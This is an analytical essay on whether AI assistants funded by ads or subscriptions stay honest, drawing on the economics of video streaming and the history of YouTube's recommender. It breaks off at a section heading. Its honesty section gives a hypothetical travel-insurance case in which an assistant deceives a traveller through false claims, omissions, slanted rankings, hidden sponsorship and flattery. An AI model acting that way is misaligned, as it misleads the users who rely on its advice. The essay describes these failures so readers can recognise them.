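# Subscription and advertising in video on demand as a guide to funding honest AI assistants

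## How video services and AI assistants are paid for

Video on demand is video that viewers can start whenever they choose. The services that supply it earn money from viewers, advertisers, or both. Subscription video earns money only from a regular fee that viewers pay. The Criterion Channel, a library of classic and art-house films, works this way, as Netflix did until 2022. Ad-funded video, such as most of YouTube, is free to viewers and earns money from advertisers. A hybrid menu lets users choose between paying to avoid ads and accepting ads for a lower price or none. Netflix now sells a cheaper plan with ads alongside more expensive plans without them.

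These labels describe individual plans better than whole companies. YouTube also sells an ad-free membership, YouTube Premium. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company Alphabet, put YouTube's annual revenue from ads and subscriptions at more than $60 billion. Two people can watch the same clip, one with ads that advertisers paid for and the other with a paid membership that removes them.

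An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks. It is built on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Its makers can charge users or advertisers, as video services do, but they can also sell to businesses, which a film service mostly can't. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named four sources of revenue: advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to enterprises, and usage-based APIs, which let other companies connect their software to the model and pay by the amount they use. An assistant could therefore have a free plan without ads if businesses and paying subscribers bring in enough to cover its cost.

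### Which assistants carry ads

The table gives the position in early December 2026, with the date of the latest information behind each row.

| Assistant or plan | Who pays | Ads next to answers | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | Advertisers | Yes; users can opt out for fewer daily messages | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | Subscribers (low fee) and advertisers | Yes | October 2026 |
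| ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Education | Subscribers and institutions | No | October 2026 |
| Claude | Subscribers, businesses and developers; they also carry the free plan | No | February 2026 |
| Gemini app | Subscribers, and Google's other income | Not yet; Google is hiring to build them | December 2026 |
| Google AI Mode | Advertisers | Yes | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | Mainly Meta's advertising business | Chats inform ads on Facebook and Instagram | December 2025 |
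| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisers (free consumer version); employers (work version) | Yes, in the free version | 2025 |
| Perplexity | Subscribers and businesses | No, after a trial that began in 2024 | Early 2026 |

The rows for Meta AI, Copilot and Perplexity are the oldest, and companies change these arrangements quickly. Readers should check a company's current terms before relying on its row for a decision.

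ChatGPT has the most complex set of payment options. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, on the Free and Go plans only (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Go subscribers therefore pay a fee and still see ads, as subscribers to Netflix's cheaper plan do. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, an option that is unusual in video. OpenAI describes no such option for Go, so subscribers who don't want ads have to upgrade to Plus or Pro.

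The ads appear separately from the answer, under a "sponsored" label. OpenAI's system chooses an ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. For example, someone asking about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI said that during the test it would not show ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics.

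Some of these limits have already changed. The February test covered only logged-in users, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, as Digiday reported in *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI has promised to keep at least one plan without ads but has not ruled out bringing them to more of its paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In September, OpenAI started testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026), drawing on Reuters. The name suggests that a business would pay for something the user talks to, which would put advertising much closer to the conversation than a labelled box underneath it does.

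Google runs two products that are easy to confuse. AI Mode is part of Google Search. It answers queries in writing and takes follow-up questions. The Gemini app is a separate assistant, comparable to ChatGPT. Ads reached AI Mode first. In May, Google announced tests of further ad formats there in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). In October, it extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, as Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. At the same time, it introduced ads in the United States that can appear during follow-up questions, several turns into an exchange.

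The Gemini app has no ads yet, but it probably will soon. In April Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that the company was open to ads in the app and that formats from AI Mode could carry over, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026). By October the app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. In December Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, described an opening at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, for an engineering director to develop ads for the app. The plan is to use context from several messages in a chat to choose relevant ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising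 work.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It earns its money from subscriptions, businesses and developers. Perplexity, a search assistant, began showing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but later dropped them. Microsoft has sold ads in the consumer version of Copilot since 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat.

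Meta AI shows why the third column of the table is not enough on its own to judge an assistant's ties to advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with the assistant in most countries to personalise the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. An assistant can therefore bring in advertising money without showing ads in the chat. The Gemini app is a milder case, since it belongs to a company that gets most of its revenue from advertising. Claude's maker has no advertising business. When judging an assistant, it helps to ask both whether ads appear next to the answers and whether what users say in the chat makes ads elsewhere more valuable.

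### How large ChatGPT's ad business is

Companies usually report a young business's revenue as an annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $250 million last month has a run rate of $3 billion, regardless of what it earned in the previous eleven months.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported an annualized run rate of $100 million for its ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. On August 31 OpenAI reported a rate of $1 billion, with ads on sale in over 40 countries. On October 21 it added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The number of advertisers had been about 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December OpenAI's chief financial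 officer, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30), up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

The $3 billion figure includes a seasonal spike, because brands spend heavily around Cyber Monday and bid against each other for the same space. EconoTimes doesn't say what period the calculation used. If OpenAI multiplied a single week's revenue by 52, it treated Cyber Monday spending as if it lasted all year. The $2 billion figure is safer to use until there are figures for an ordinary month in 2027. Even at $2 billion, the business grew twentyfold between March and November.

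Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads made up roughly 4% of it before the holidays and 6% at the peak. Those ad run rates equal between a thirtieth and a twentieth of the $60 billion YouTube took in from ads and subscriptions in 2025. The pre-holiday rate of $2 billion is about $1.70 per year for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT weekly. The figure is higher for each person who sees ads, since some users pay for ad-free plans or live where OpenAI sells no ads, but one subscriber paying $5 a month would still bring in as much as dozens of average users do through ads.

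OpenAI is likely to face pressure to increase that number. Its total revenue was flat over October and November, and EconoTimes reports that quarterly performance ran nearly 20% below its internal projections. Reuters, as carried by 凤凰网, linked the expansion of ads to a wish for more revenue before a possible stock market listing. How advertisers pay also matters, because an ad that someone ignores is worth little under the two methods that OpenAI says most campaigns now use: cost-per-click bidding, where the advertiser pays when somebody clicks, and bidding that aims at an outcome such as a purchase.

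### What an honest answer requires

An honest assistant says only what it has reason to believe, leaves out nothing the user needs, and does not hide whose interest a recommendation serves. An assistant can fall short of this in five ways. Suppose a traveller with a heart condition asks an assistant about travel insurance, and one insurer, Northway, is an advertiser.

- False statement: the assistant tells the traveller that Northway covers existing heart conditions, and Northway does not.
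- Omission: it describes Northway's cover accurately and never mentions that existing conditions are excluded.
- Slanted selection or framing: it compares five insurers, every figure correct, and ranks them by the one feature on which Northway wins.
- Undisclosed sponsorship: it recommends Northway, perhaps with good reason, without revealing that Northway paid for the mention.
- Flattery: the traveller says they feel fit enough to go uninsured, and the assistant praises their good judgement.

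A fact-checker with the policy documents could catch the false statement from the answer alone. To catch the omission, a reader would have to know what this particular traveller needed to hear. Slant is harder still to detect, because any comparison has to put something first, so a single ranking that favours Northway proves very little. The evidence would have to come from many answers, with and without the sponsor. Steering is when a company uses selection, ranking or framing to move users towards a sponsored option. Undisclosed sponsorship differs in that the advice may be good, but the traveller still loses the chance to discount it or look for a second opinion.

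An assistant funded entirely by subscriptions can still flatter its users, since pleased customers may be more likely to renew. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. OpenAI has promised "answer independence", under which ads do not influence what ChatGPT says. That promise covers only the influence of sponsors, so a company could keep it fully and still have a flattering assistant.

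### The decision

A company has to decide whether to fund an assistant through fees, ads or both, and many others, including regulators, corporate buyers and ordinary users, have to judge its choice. They all first need to know what each source of revenue encourages a company to do, and whether the history of ad-funded and subscription video bears that out. Video is an imperfect guide because an assistant may advise someone on insurance and a film does not, so some lessons won't apply to assistants, and identifying them takes care. The company then has to choose which plans to offer, at what price and with how much advertising; how to keep sponsors out of the answers; and what to train the assistant on and measure it by. Whatever the design, even one without ads, outsiders will want a way to notice if the answers change and a reason to believe that the company will keep its promises when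 revenue falls short.

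## Working out what each source of revenue rewards

Advertisers pay a video service to show people their messages. The price depends on how many people see a message and what those people might buy, and hardly at all on how much anyone enjoyed the programme. Subscribers pay for the programmes themselves, so the service can charge more when subscribers value them more. Economists have studied the effects of this difference since the 1950s, mostly in television.

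### Two programmes and two kinds of money

Suppose a service can offer programme A, which 1,000 viewers would each pay up to $1 to watch, and programme B, which 200 viewers would each pay up to $10 to watch. Advertisers pay $0.50 per viewer.

| Programme | Viewers | Value to each viewer | Ad revenue | Revenue if sold at its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | $1 | $500 | $1,000 |
| B | 200 | $10 | $100 | $2,000 |

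A earns five times as much as B from advertising, but B earns twice as much as A when the service sells each programme at its value. Ad revenue depends on the number of viewers, while sales revenue also depends on the price they will accept. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) uses the same formulas for social media. Advertising earns a fixed sum per user, and subscription earns the fee times the number of users who accept it.

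If each programme costs $400 to make, an ad-funded service makes A and turns down B, although B is worth $2,000 to its viewers. An ad-funded service would also earn nothing extra from better writing that raised B's value from $10 to $12 for each of its 200 fans without attracting anyone new. A service that sells B could earn $400 more from the same improvement.

Advertisers value some viewers more than others, which the example ignores. Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, point out that advertisers care most about people who are ready to change what they buy and who buy a lot of it. If B is about sailing and boat sellers pay $3 per viewer, B earns $600 and overtakes A. Advertising can therefore support a programme with a small audience because of what that audience buys. Most ChatGPT campaigns pay by the click or the purchase, which ties revenue even more closely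 to buying.

The example also assumes that every fan of B values it equally. Suppose instead that 100 fans value it at $16 and 100 at $4. The total value is still $2,000, but the best single price is $16, which earns $1,600 and excludes 100 people who could have watched at no extra cost. They could have watched if the video had been free and funded by ads.

### What a flat fee changes

Subscription video usually charges one fee for a whole catalogue, which weakens the case for B considerably. If the fee is $10 a month and B's 200 fans each value the rest of the catalogue at $25, they would stay without B, so B adds nothing to revenue. A is worth only $1 to each of its viewers, but if 150 of them value the rest of the catalogue at $9.50, they would cancel without A. Offering A therefore keeps $1,500 a month in revenue, which makes it worth more to the service than B, as it was under advertising.

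B brings in much more if its fans want nothing else in the catalogue, because they would then pay the fee for B alone and the service would gain up to $2,000. Under a flat fee, a programme's value to the service depends on how many people it persuades to join or stay, so the service responds mainly to customers who are close to joining or leaving. A devoted subscriber who would pay three times the fee has little influence on what the service makes. The service could raise the fee to collect more from devoted subscribers, but everyone pays the same fee, so people who were already hesitating would leave.

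The best-known models of television avoid this problem by covering one programme or channel at a time. Wildman and Owen (1985), in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, did analyse competition between bundles of channels, but called their analysis a first step. Results about "pay-TV" need some care because they often describe a seller who can charge for each programme or channel, which Netflix does not do.

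### Which programmes get made

Peter Steiner's 1952 model explains why competing channels might all show the same thing. In Anderson and Gabszewicz's version, 67% of viewers will watch only game shows and the rest only sports. Two competing channels would both choose game shows, because half the game-show audience (33.5% of viewers) is slightly more than the whole sports audience (33%). A single company that owned both channels would show one of each, since a second game show would only take viewers from its first. With three competing channels, one would show sports, because a third of the game-show audience is only about 22% of viewers.

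Steiner's result assumes that viewers watch only their favourite type of programme and don't mind ads. Beebe questioned the first assumption in 1977. If everyone will put up with a game show when nothing better is on, a company that owns both channels has no reason to make anything else, whereas competing channels would offer variety. Steiner's argument also depends on a shortage of channels, which an on-demand library doesn't have, so it applies less to YouTube than it did to television in the 1950s.

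The cost of making programmes is a more lasting problem. Spence and Owen (1977), in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, studied how costs bias the selection of programmes. *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising* (Cunningham and Alexander, 2002), a staff paper for the US communications regulator, summarises their finding that some programmes never appear even though their benefits exceed their costs, because the broadcaster can't collect enough of those benefits. Pay television reduces this bias compared with competing ad-funded channels, and an ad-funded monopoly makes it worse.

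The two programmes show why pay television reduces the bias without removing it. If A and B cost $600 each, advertising pays for neither, but charging viewers what each programme is worth to them pays for both. However, if the version of B whose fans value it at either $16 or $4 costs $1,800, no single price can cover that cost. The most it can raise is $1,600, even though the programme is worth making because its viewers value it at $2,000 in total.

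### How many ads viewers see

The early models took the number of ads and their price as fixed. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 1999; final version 2005) lets broadcasters choose how many ads to run. Two channels compete, and each viewer watches at most one programme. The viewer's benefit is β − γa − τλ, where β is the value of an ideal programme, γ is the annoyance from one ad, and a is the number of ads. λ is how far the programme is from the viewer's taste, and τ is how much that distance matters. Advertisers differ in what they would pay to reach a viewer, so a channel must lower its ad price to run more ads.

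Ads have some social value in this model because people learn from them about products they would otherwise not know of. The number of ads is best for society when the amount the next advertiser would pay to reach a viewer equals the monetary value of that viewer's annoyance. A channel instead keeps adding ads until the extra revenue from its remaining viewers no longer makes up for the viewers it loses, so it ignores annoyance that drives nobody away.

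The market can run too few ads or too many. In an invented example, the keenest advertiser would pay 10 cents to reach a viewer, each further advertiser would pay half a cent less, and τ is $1. If an ad annoys a viewer by 1 cent, the best number is 18 ads per programme, but by Anderson and Coate's formulas the market would run between nine and ten. If an ad annoys a viewer by 8 cents, the best number is four, but the market would run between six and seven. The market runs too few ads in the first case because each channel is the only way to reach its own viewers, so it limits ads to keep their price up, and competition for viewers pushes the number down further.

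If channels can also charge viewers, a channel in the 8-cent case can drop one ad, charge 8 cents more and leave the viewer no worse off. This raises the channel's profit whenever the ad added less than 8 cents in revenue per viewer, so each channel cuts down to two ads. The fee gives channels a reason to consider viewers' annoyance even when the ads wouldn't have driven anyone away.

Viewers don't necessarily gain from this. In the example, the fee is 82 cents and the two remaining ads add 16 cents of annoyance, for a full price of 98 cents. Before the fee, the full price was about 52 cents, all of it annoyance. This assumes that viewers value the programmes enough to keep watching. Anderson and Coate prove more generally that if the number of programmes stays the same and channels charge a fee, broadcasters gain while viewers and advertisers lose. The case for fees is stronger when they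 fund programmes that ads could not support, like B, though even then the total benefit to society can rise or fall.

Steiner's duplication disappears in this model because two channels with identical programmes could compete only by cutting ads, and they would cut them to zero. The channels therefore choose different types of programme. Anderson and Coate note that real programmes of the same type are not identical, which allows some duplication in practice.

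*Content and advertising in the media* (Peitz and Valletti, 2008) compares free-to-air channels, which earn only from ads, with pay-TV channels, which earn from both ads and viewers. When viewers strongly dislike ads, free-to-air channels run more of them than pay-TV channels do. Free-to-air channels also tend to offer more similar content, while pay-TV channels always make their content as different as possible. According to Anderson and Gabszewicz, channels that charge viewers offer different content to avoid a price war, while strong demand from advertisers leads channels to pursue the same large audience. More variety is not always better for viewers, since channels trying to avoid a price war may differ more than viewers would like. Because pay-TV in this model still carries ads, it resembles Netflix's current hybrid menu more than the ad-free Netflix of before 2022.

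### How much a service invests in quality

In these television models, the quality of each programme is fixed. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, let a platform choose both its quality and a menu of plans. They find that quality is at least as high on a subscription platform as on a hybrid one, and at least as high on a hybrid platform as on a purely ad-funded one, and that more profitable ads lower quality.

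An ad-supported plan competes with the paid plan on the same platform. In a simplified case, one keen viewer values the catalogue at $10 and ten casual viewers value it at 50 cents each. A platform that sells only subscriptions earns the most by charging $10 and serving only the keen viewer. It could then add a free plan with ads that earn $1 from each casual viewer but would make the catalogue worth $4 less to the keen viewer. The keen viewer could take the free plan and enjoy $6 of value, so the platform can charge only $4 for the ad-free plan. Its total revenue still rises from $10 to $14.

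Suppose a platform could make its catalogue 50% better for $3. The subscription platform would do it, because it could then raise its price from $10 to $15. The hybrid platform would not, because its free plan would improve too. The keen viewer would value the ad-free plan at $15 and the free plan at $11, so the platform could still charge only the $4 difference.

This hybrid platform also has a reason to make its ads more annoying. If they annoyed the keen viewer by $5 instead of $4, it could charge $5 for the ad-free plan. Ichihashi and colleagues find the same incentive in their full model. For viewers who value the service least, the platform prefers the more annoying of two ads that earn the same revenue, and it may also hold back its best programmes. Both choices make the cheap plan less tempting to people who might pay more.

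All this assumes that ad revenue stays the same when the catalogue improves. In one of the paper's examples, quality declines gradually as ads become more profitable and then drops to zero, at which point the platform gives everyone a worthless item and earns its money from ads. No real service could do that, because people would stop watching. Ichihashi and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out the fact that better content can attract more attention and make ads more valuable. Two extensions include this effect, and in them quality can rise with ad revenue. *Monetizing Intelligence*, a 2026 model of language-model platforms, also lets better quality raise advertising returns. Assumptions about consumers matter too. Ichihashi and colleagues report that Choi and Jeon (2023), who treat all consumers as alike, reached the opposite conclusion about hybrid platforms, finding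 a bias in favour of consumers.

The ranking is probably most reliable for an established service whose casual viewers would come regardless of quality. A service that still has to win its audience has more to gain from quality, even if advertisers pay for everything. The model also has only one platform, so it doesn't measure how much competition would help.

Lower quality doesn't always leave people worse off. In an example with a fixed catalogue, Ichihashi and colleagues compare an ad-supported menu with a flat-price subscription that three quarters of consumers buy. The ad-supported menu also serves the remaining quarter. Consumers as a whole are worse off under it than under the subscription when each ad earns little, but better off when each ad earns a lot, because the platform then opens more of its catalogue to people who would pay little.

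Liu and colleagues find a related difference in how much platforms invest in moderation, the removal of offensive or extreme posts. A subscription platform always gains from better moderation technology, while an ad-funded one may not. But if neither removes any posts, the ad-funded platform ends up with less extreme content.

### Ads that mislead

In the models above, ads annoy people but don't deceive them. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) adds users who trust ads too much. Ads in its model are informative, because a product that suits the user is more likely to look good in its ad, but some unsuitable products look good too. Sophisticated users know how often this happens. Naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the ad was targeted at them.

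Suppose a product suits half of all users. The ad makes it look good to 80% of the people it suits and 40% of the people it doesn't. Someone who sees a promising ad should put the chance that the product suits them at two in three. A naive user who thinks the second figure is only 10% will put the chance at almost nine in ten. That user will pay more for the product, so the seller will pay the platform more to show the ad.

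Acemoglu and colleagues first let the platform choose between a free plan with ads and a paid plan without them. Unless naive users are nearly as well informed as sophisticated ones, the platform chooses the free plan and fills it with ads. Naive users buy too much and are worse off than if the platform did not exist. Sophisticated users stay away, but they lose too, because the extra demand lets the seller raise its price for everyone. If the platform can offer both kinds of plan, it typically sells a subscription to sophisticated users and keeps naive ones on a plan with heavy advertising, which makes the harm worse. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem, because naive users overrate the ads and so don't mind a plan full of them.

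A naive user may choose the plan with ads because of a mistake about the ads, which undermines the common defence of hybrid menus that people who choose this plan must prefer it. But the popularity of such plans doesn't prove that anyone is naive. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) found that a platform whose users were all rational would offer only a subscription without ads. Ichihashi and colleagues, however, find that a platform can offer ad-supported plans even without naive users, because some people value the content too little to pay much for it.

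The harm from misleading ads depends on how many users are naive and how quickly they learn, and the model doesn't determine either. Acemoglu and colleagues show that experience with disappointing products reduces the harm. They also cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook, in which the median user's dislike of ads amounted to less than 10% of the benefit of using the service. They take this as a sign that ads may do harm mainly by changing what people buy and how much they pay. It could also mean that ads do little harm of any kind.

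### What this predicts for video

An ad-funded service is likely to favour programmes that draw large audiences for what they cost. It can still cover niche subjects if the programmes are cheap. If ads bring in $0.50 a viewer, a video about model trains that costs $50 to make needs only 100 viewers to cover its cost. The service is unlikely to offer expensive programmes with small, devoted audiences unless advertisers especially want to reach those people. A subscription service is likely to make some of these programmes, mainly where they win or keep subscribers, and to neglect programmes that people enjoy but wouldn't cancel over. A service with a hybrid menu is likely to keep its plan with ads clearly worse than its plan without them.

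The theory is much less clear about quality, because the result depends on how strongly better programmes attract viewers. It also offers little insight into how hard a service will try to keep people watching, because Anderson and Coate assume that each viewer watches at most one programme, and Acemoglu and colleagues fix the total time each user spends on the platform. Outside the models, an extra hour of viewing gives an ad-funded service more ads to sell, while a flat fee brings in the same amount whether a subscriber watches one film a month or one every night. But a subscription service can't see directly who is about to cancel. If it treats hours watched as the best available sign, it may try almost as hard as an ad-funded service to increase them.

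Finally, these models measure a programme's value by what viewers would pay for it. A poor viewer therefore counts for less than a rich one who enjoys the programme just as much. If viewers can't tell an inaccurate documentary from an accurate one, both have the same value by this measure, and neither advertising nor subscription gives a service any reason to get the facts right.

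## The record of advertising-funded video

YouTube is the largest video service that earns most of its money from advertising, and it has changed the goals of its software several times. Most of those changes concern the recommender, which picks the videos on a viewer's home page and in the "Up Next" list beside the current video. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), a study of religiously intolerant videos in Arabic, cites a company statement that recommendations drive more than 70% of all viewing time.

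### From views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommender was designed to maximise views. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was optimising for clicks, according to Business Insider. View counts soared, but people often hopped from video to video without finishing any, and a click on a misleading thumbnail still counted as a success. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post for YouTube's company blog, Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and keeps landing on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

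In March 2012 YouTube began ranking suggested videos by how long people watched, and it later announced the same change for search. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube argued that people who watch more are probably happier with what they have found, and that more viewing gives its partners more chances to earn revenue. It also said it had a lot of growing to do, comparing its 4 billion hours a month with the several hours a day that an average household spends watching television. YouTube aimed to increase watch time across the whole viewing session, so a video benefited if it led to more viewing afterwards. YouTube warned creators that shortening their videos to raise the completion rate wouldn't help them.

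By 2016 YouTube was using neural networks to choose its recommendations. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a two-stage system. The first stage cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, using the viewer's watch and search history among other things. The second scores each candidate and sorts the list. The score estimates expected watch time, which is the average time the viewer would spend watching the video each time YouTube offers it, including the times the viewer ignores it.

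Suppose YouTube offers two videos 100 times each. Viewers click on the first 20 times and watch it for one minute on average. They click on the second five times and watch it for ten minutes on average. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, with four times as many clicks, while ranking by watch time puts the second on top, with 0.5 minutes watched per offer against 0.2.

The score comes from weighted logistic regression, as The Morning Paper's 2016 summary explains. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, which is the number of offers clicked divided by the number not clicked. YouTube's version weights each click by the time watched, so the odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for the first video and 50/95, or about 0.53, for the second. Both are close to the true averages because viewers ignore most of what YouTube offers them.

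Like YouTube, the free, ad-funded streaming service Tubi trains its recommender to predict watch time. In *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025) give the commercial reason for this, that longer viewing leads to more revenue.

### Why YouTube added surveys

Watch time counts an hour a viewer regrets the same as an hour they are glad of. Covington and Adams acknowledged the difficulty, writing that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". Goodrow mentions staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

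YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and it holds back some real responses to check the predictions. Arab News reported that the company wanted to avoid the bad feeling people have after hours of uninspired programmes. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported that, according to a spokeswoman, the recommender shifted towards viewer satisfaction in 2016. They also reported that YouTube had since introduced an internal measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it worked. They thought less clear targets like this one could slow the growth of ad revenue.

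Satisfaction is also a flawed measure because people can be very satisfied with something false, as Goodrow concedes about videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Viewers who choose such a channel tend to agree with it.

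For news and information, YouTube therefore added ratings that don't depend on whether viewers like a video. Human evaluators follow published guidelines to rate how accurate and trustworthy videos are, with help from doctors on medical subjects, and software extends their ratings to the rest of the site. Since 2019 the recommender has also demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules. Goodrow reports that in the United States this cut watch time of borderline videos from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%. The figure is YouTube's own, and Goodrow doesn't give the starting level.

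### More ad breaks and fewer mainstream videos

Ad revenue influences what creators make as well as what the recommender shows people. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, measured the effect on creators using a YouTube rule that allowed only one ad break in videos shorter than ten minutes but any number in longer ones. Few creators knew about the rule until November 2015, when YouTube launched an ad-placement tool that made the option of adding more breaks obvious.

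The study covers more than 15,000 German channels and over a million videos, and finds that being able to run more ad breaks cut the share of mainstream videos by about 20 percentage points. Drafts from 2019 and 2021 report the same effect. Kerkhof's German summary, *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* (2024), puts the drop more exactly at 22.6 points from an average of 44.8%, or roughly half.

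Kerkhof looked only at channels whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes and compared them by how close that length was to the threshold. A creator who usually made nine-minute videos could stretch them to ten far more easily than one who made three-minute videos, and neither had chosen that length with the rule in mind. Simply comparing channels that made longer videos with channels that didn't would be misleading, since creators who care most about money may also choose different subjects. That simple comparison showed no effect, so the finding depends on Kerkhof's method. Two checks in the 2021 draft support the finding. Before November 2015, closeness to ten minutes had no clear effect on how mainstream a channel was, and afterwards the effect was mostly absent among channels that ran no ads.

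Kerkhof explains the result by arguing that viewers treat ads as a price. Someone who makes the same make-up tutorials as everybody else loses viewers by adding ad breaks, while someone with an unusual subject risks losing fewer. The result agrees with the later economic models, in which channels differ to soften competition, and goes against Steiner's prediction that advertising makes channels copy each other. The type of ad seems to matter. Kerkhof contrasts the result with a study by Sun and Zhu (2013) of a Chinese blogging platform, where the ads were unobtrusive and bloggers moved towards popular topics once they could share in the revenue.

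A video counts as "mainstream" if it is tagged with one of the top 1% of keywords by views in its category that month. This measure is crude. In film and animation, the five leading keywords include "deutsch" and "german", so a creator who dropped one of those tags could look less mainstream without changing subject. According to the 2021 draft, the affected creators also uploaded about two more videos a month and only slightly fewer mainstream ones, so they mostly added niche videos to what they already made. Across the channels studied, the number of different keywords grew by 44%, but videos remained as concentrated on the popular ones.

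Viewers were not clearly better off. The share of positive ratings fell about four percentage points from 91%, although people may have been reacting to the extra ads rather than the videos. Every channel in the main comparison already ran ads, so the study measures the effect of more advertising and doesn't show what the same creators would have made for subscribers.

### Whether recommendations lead viewers to extremes

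The best-known charge against YouTube is that a recommender built to hold attention will lead people to ever more extreme videos. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) tested this by tracking commenters on political channels over several years and simulating walks through YouTube's recommendations. Commenters did move from milder channels to more extreme ones, but the simulations gave weaker support. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports that about 5% of the simulated routes led from moderate to extreme channels, and puts the figure in another early audit at 16%.

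Both figures come from automated accounts with no viewing history, so YouTube couldn't personalise their recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* used accounts that had each first watched videos of a particular political leaning. It found that recommendations matched that leaning and became more radical as the accounts followed them, especially on the right. But an account that always accepts the next recommendation isn't much like a person, who can close the page or search for something else.

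Studies of real viewers are more reassuring. *Deradicalizing YouTube* cites a study finding that most people who watch far-right videos reach them from a search, the home page or another website, rather than through a chain of recommendations. However, YouTube fills much of the home page with recommendations. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen et al., 2023) paired survey answers with browsing records from 1,181 people in the United States in 2020. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to these channels or followed external links to them, and non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

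Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* points out that records like these can't separate what viewers wanted from what the recommender pushed. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to do this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube treated them all as that person. One bot then continued with the videos the person had chosen, while the others followed only recommendations, according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on the recommender ended up with less partisan viewing than the person did. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material, so in those cases the recommender moved viewing towards the middle.

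*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested how recommendations affect opinions rather than viewing. Nearly 9,000 participants used a copy of YouTube on which the researchers controlled whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted. Slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy, though the exposure was short.

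These results conflict less than they seem to. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, by Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, shows that an audit's conclusions depend on many design choices. The studies also cover different periods, and YouTube kept changing its recommender between them. There is fairly good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in the early 2020s did not radicalise the average viewer. The evidence is much weaker for the years when YouTube optimised for watch time with fewer checks, and researchers can no longer run their bots on the old system.

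The audits also measure how partisan or extreme a video is, not whether it is true. A recommender could steer people towards the political centre and still recommend videos that give bad medical advice.

### Advertisers who want safer videos

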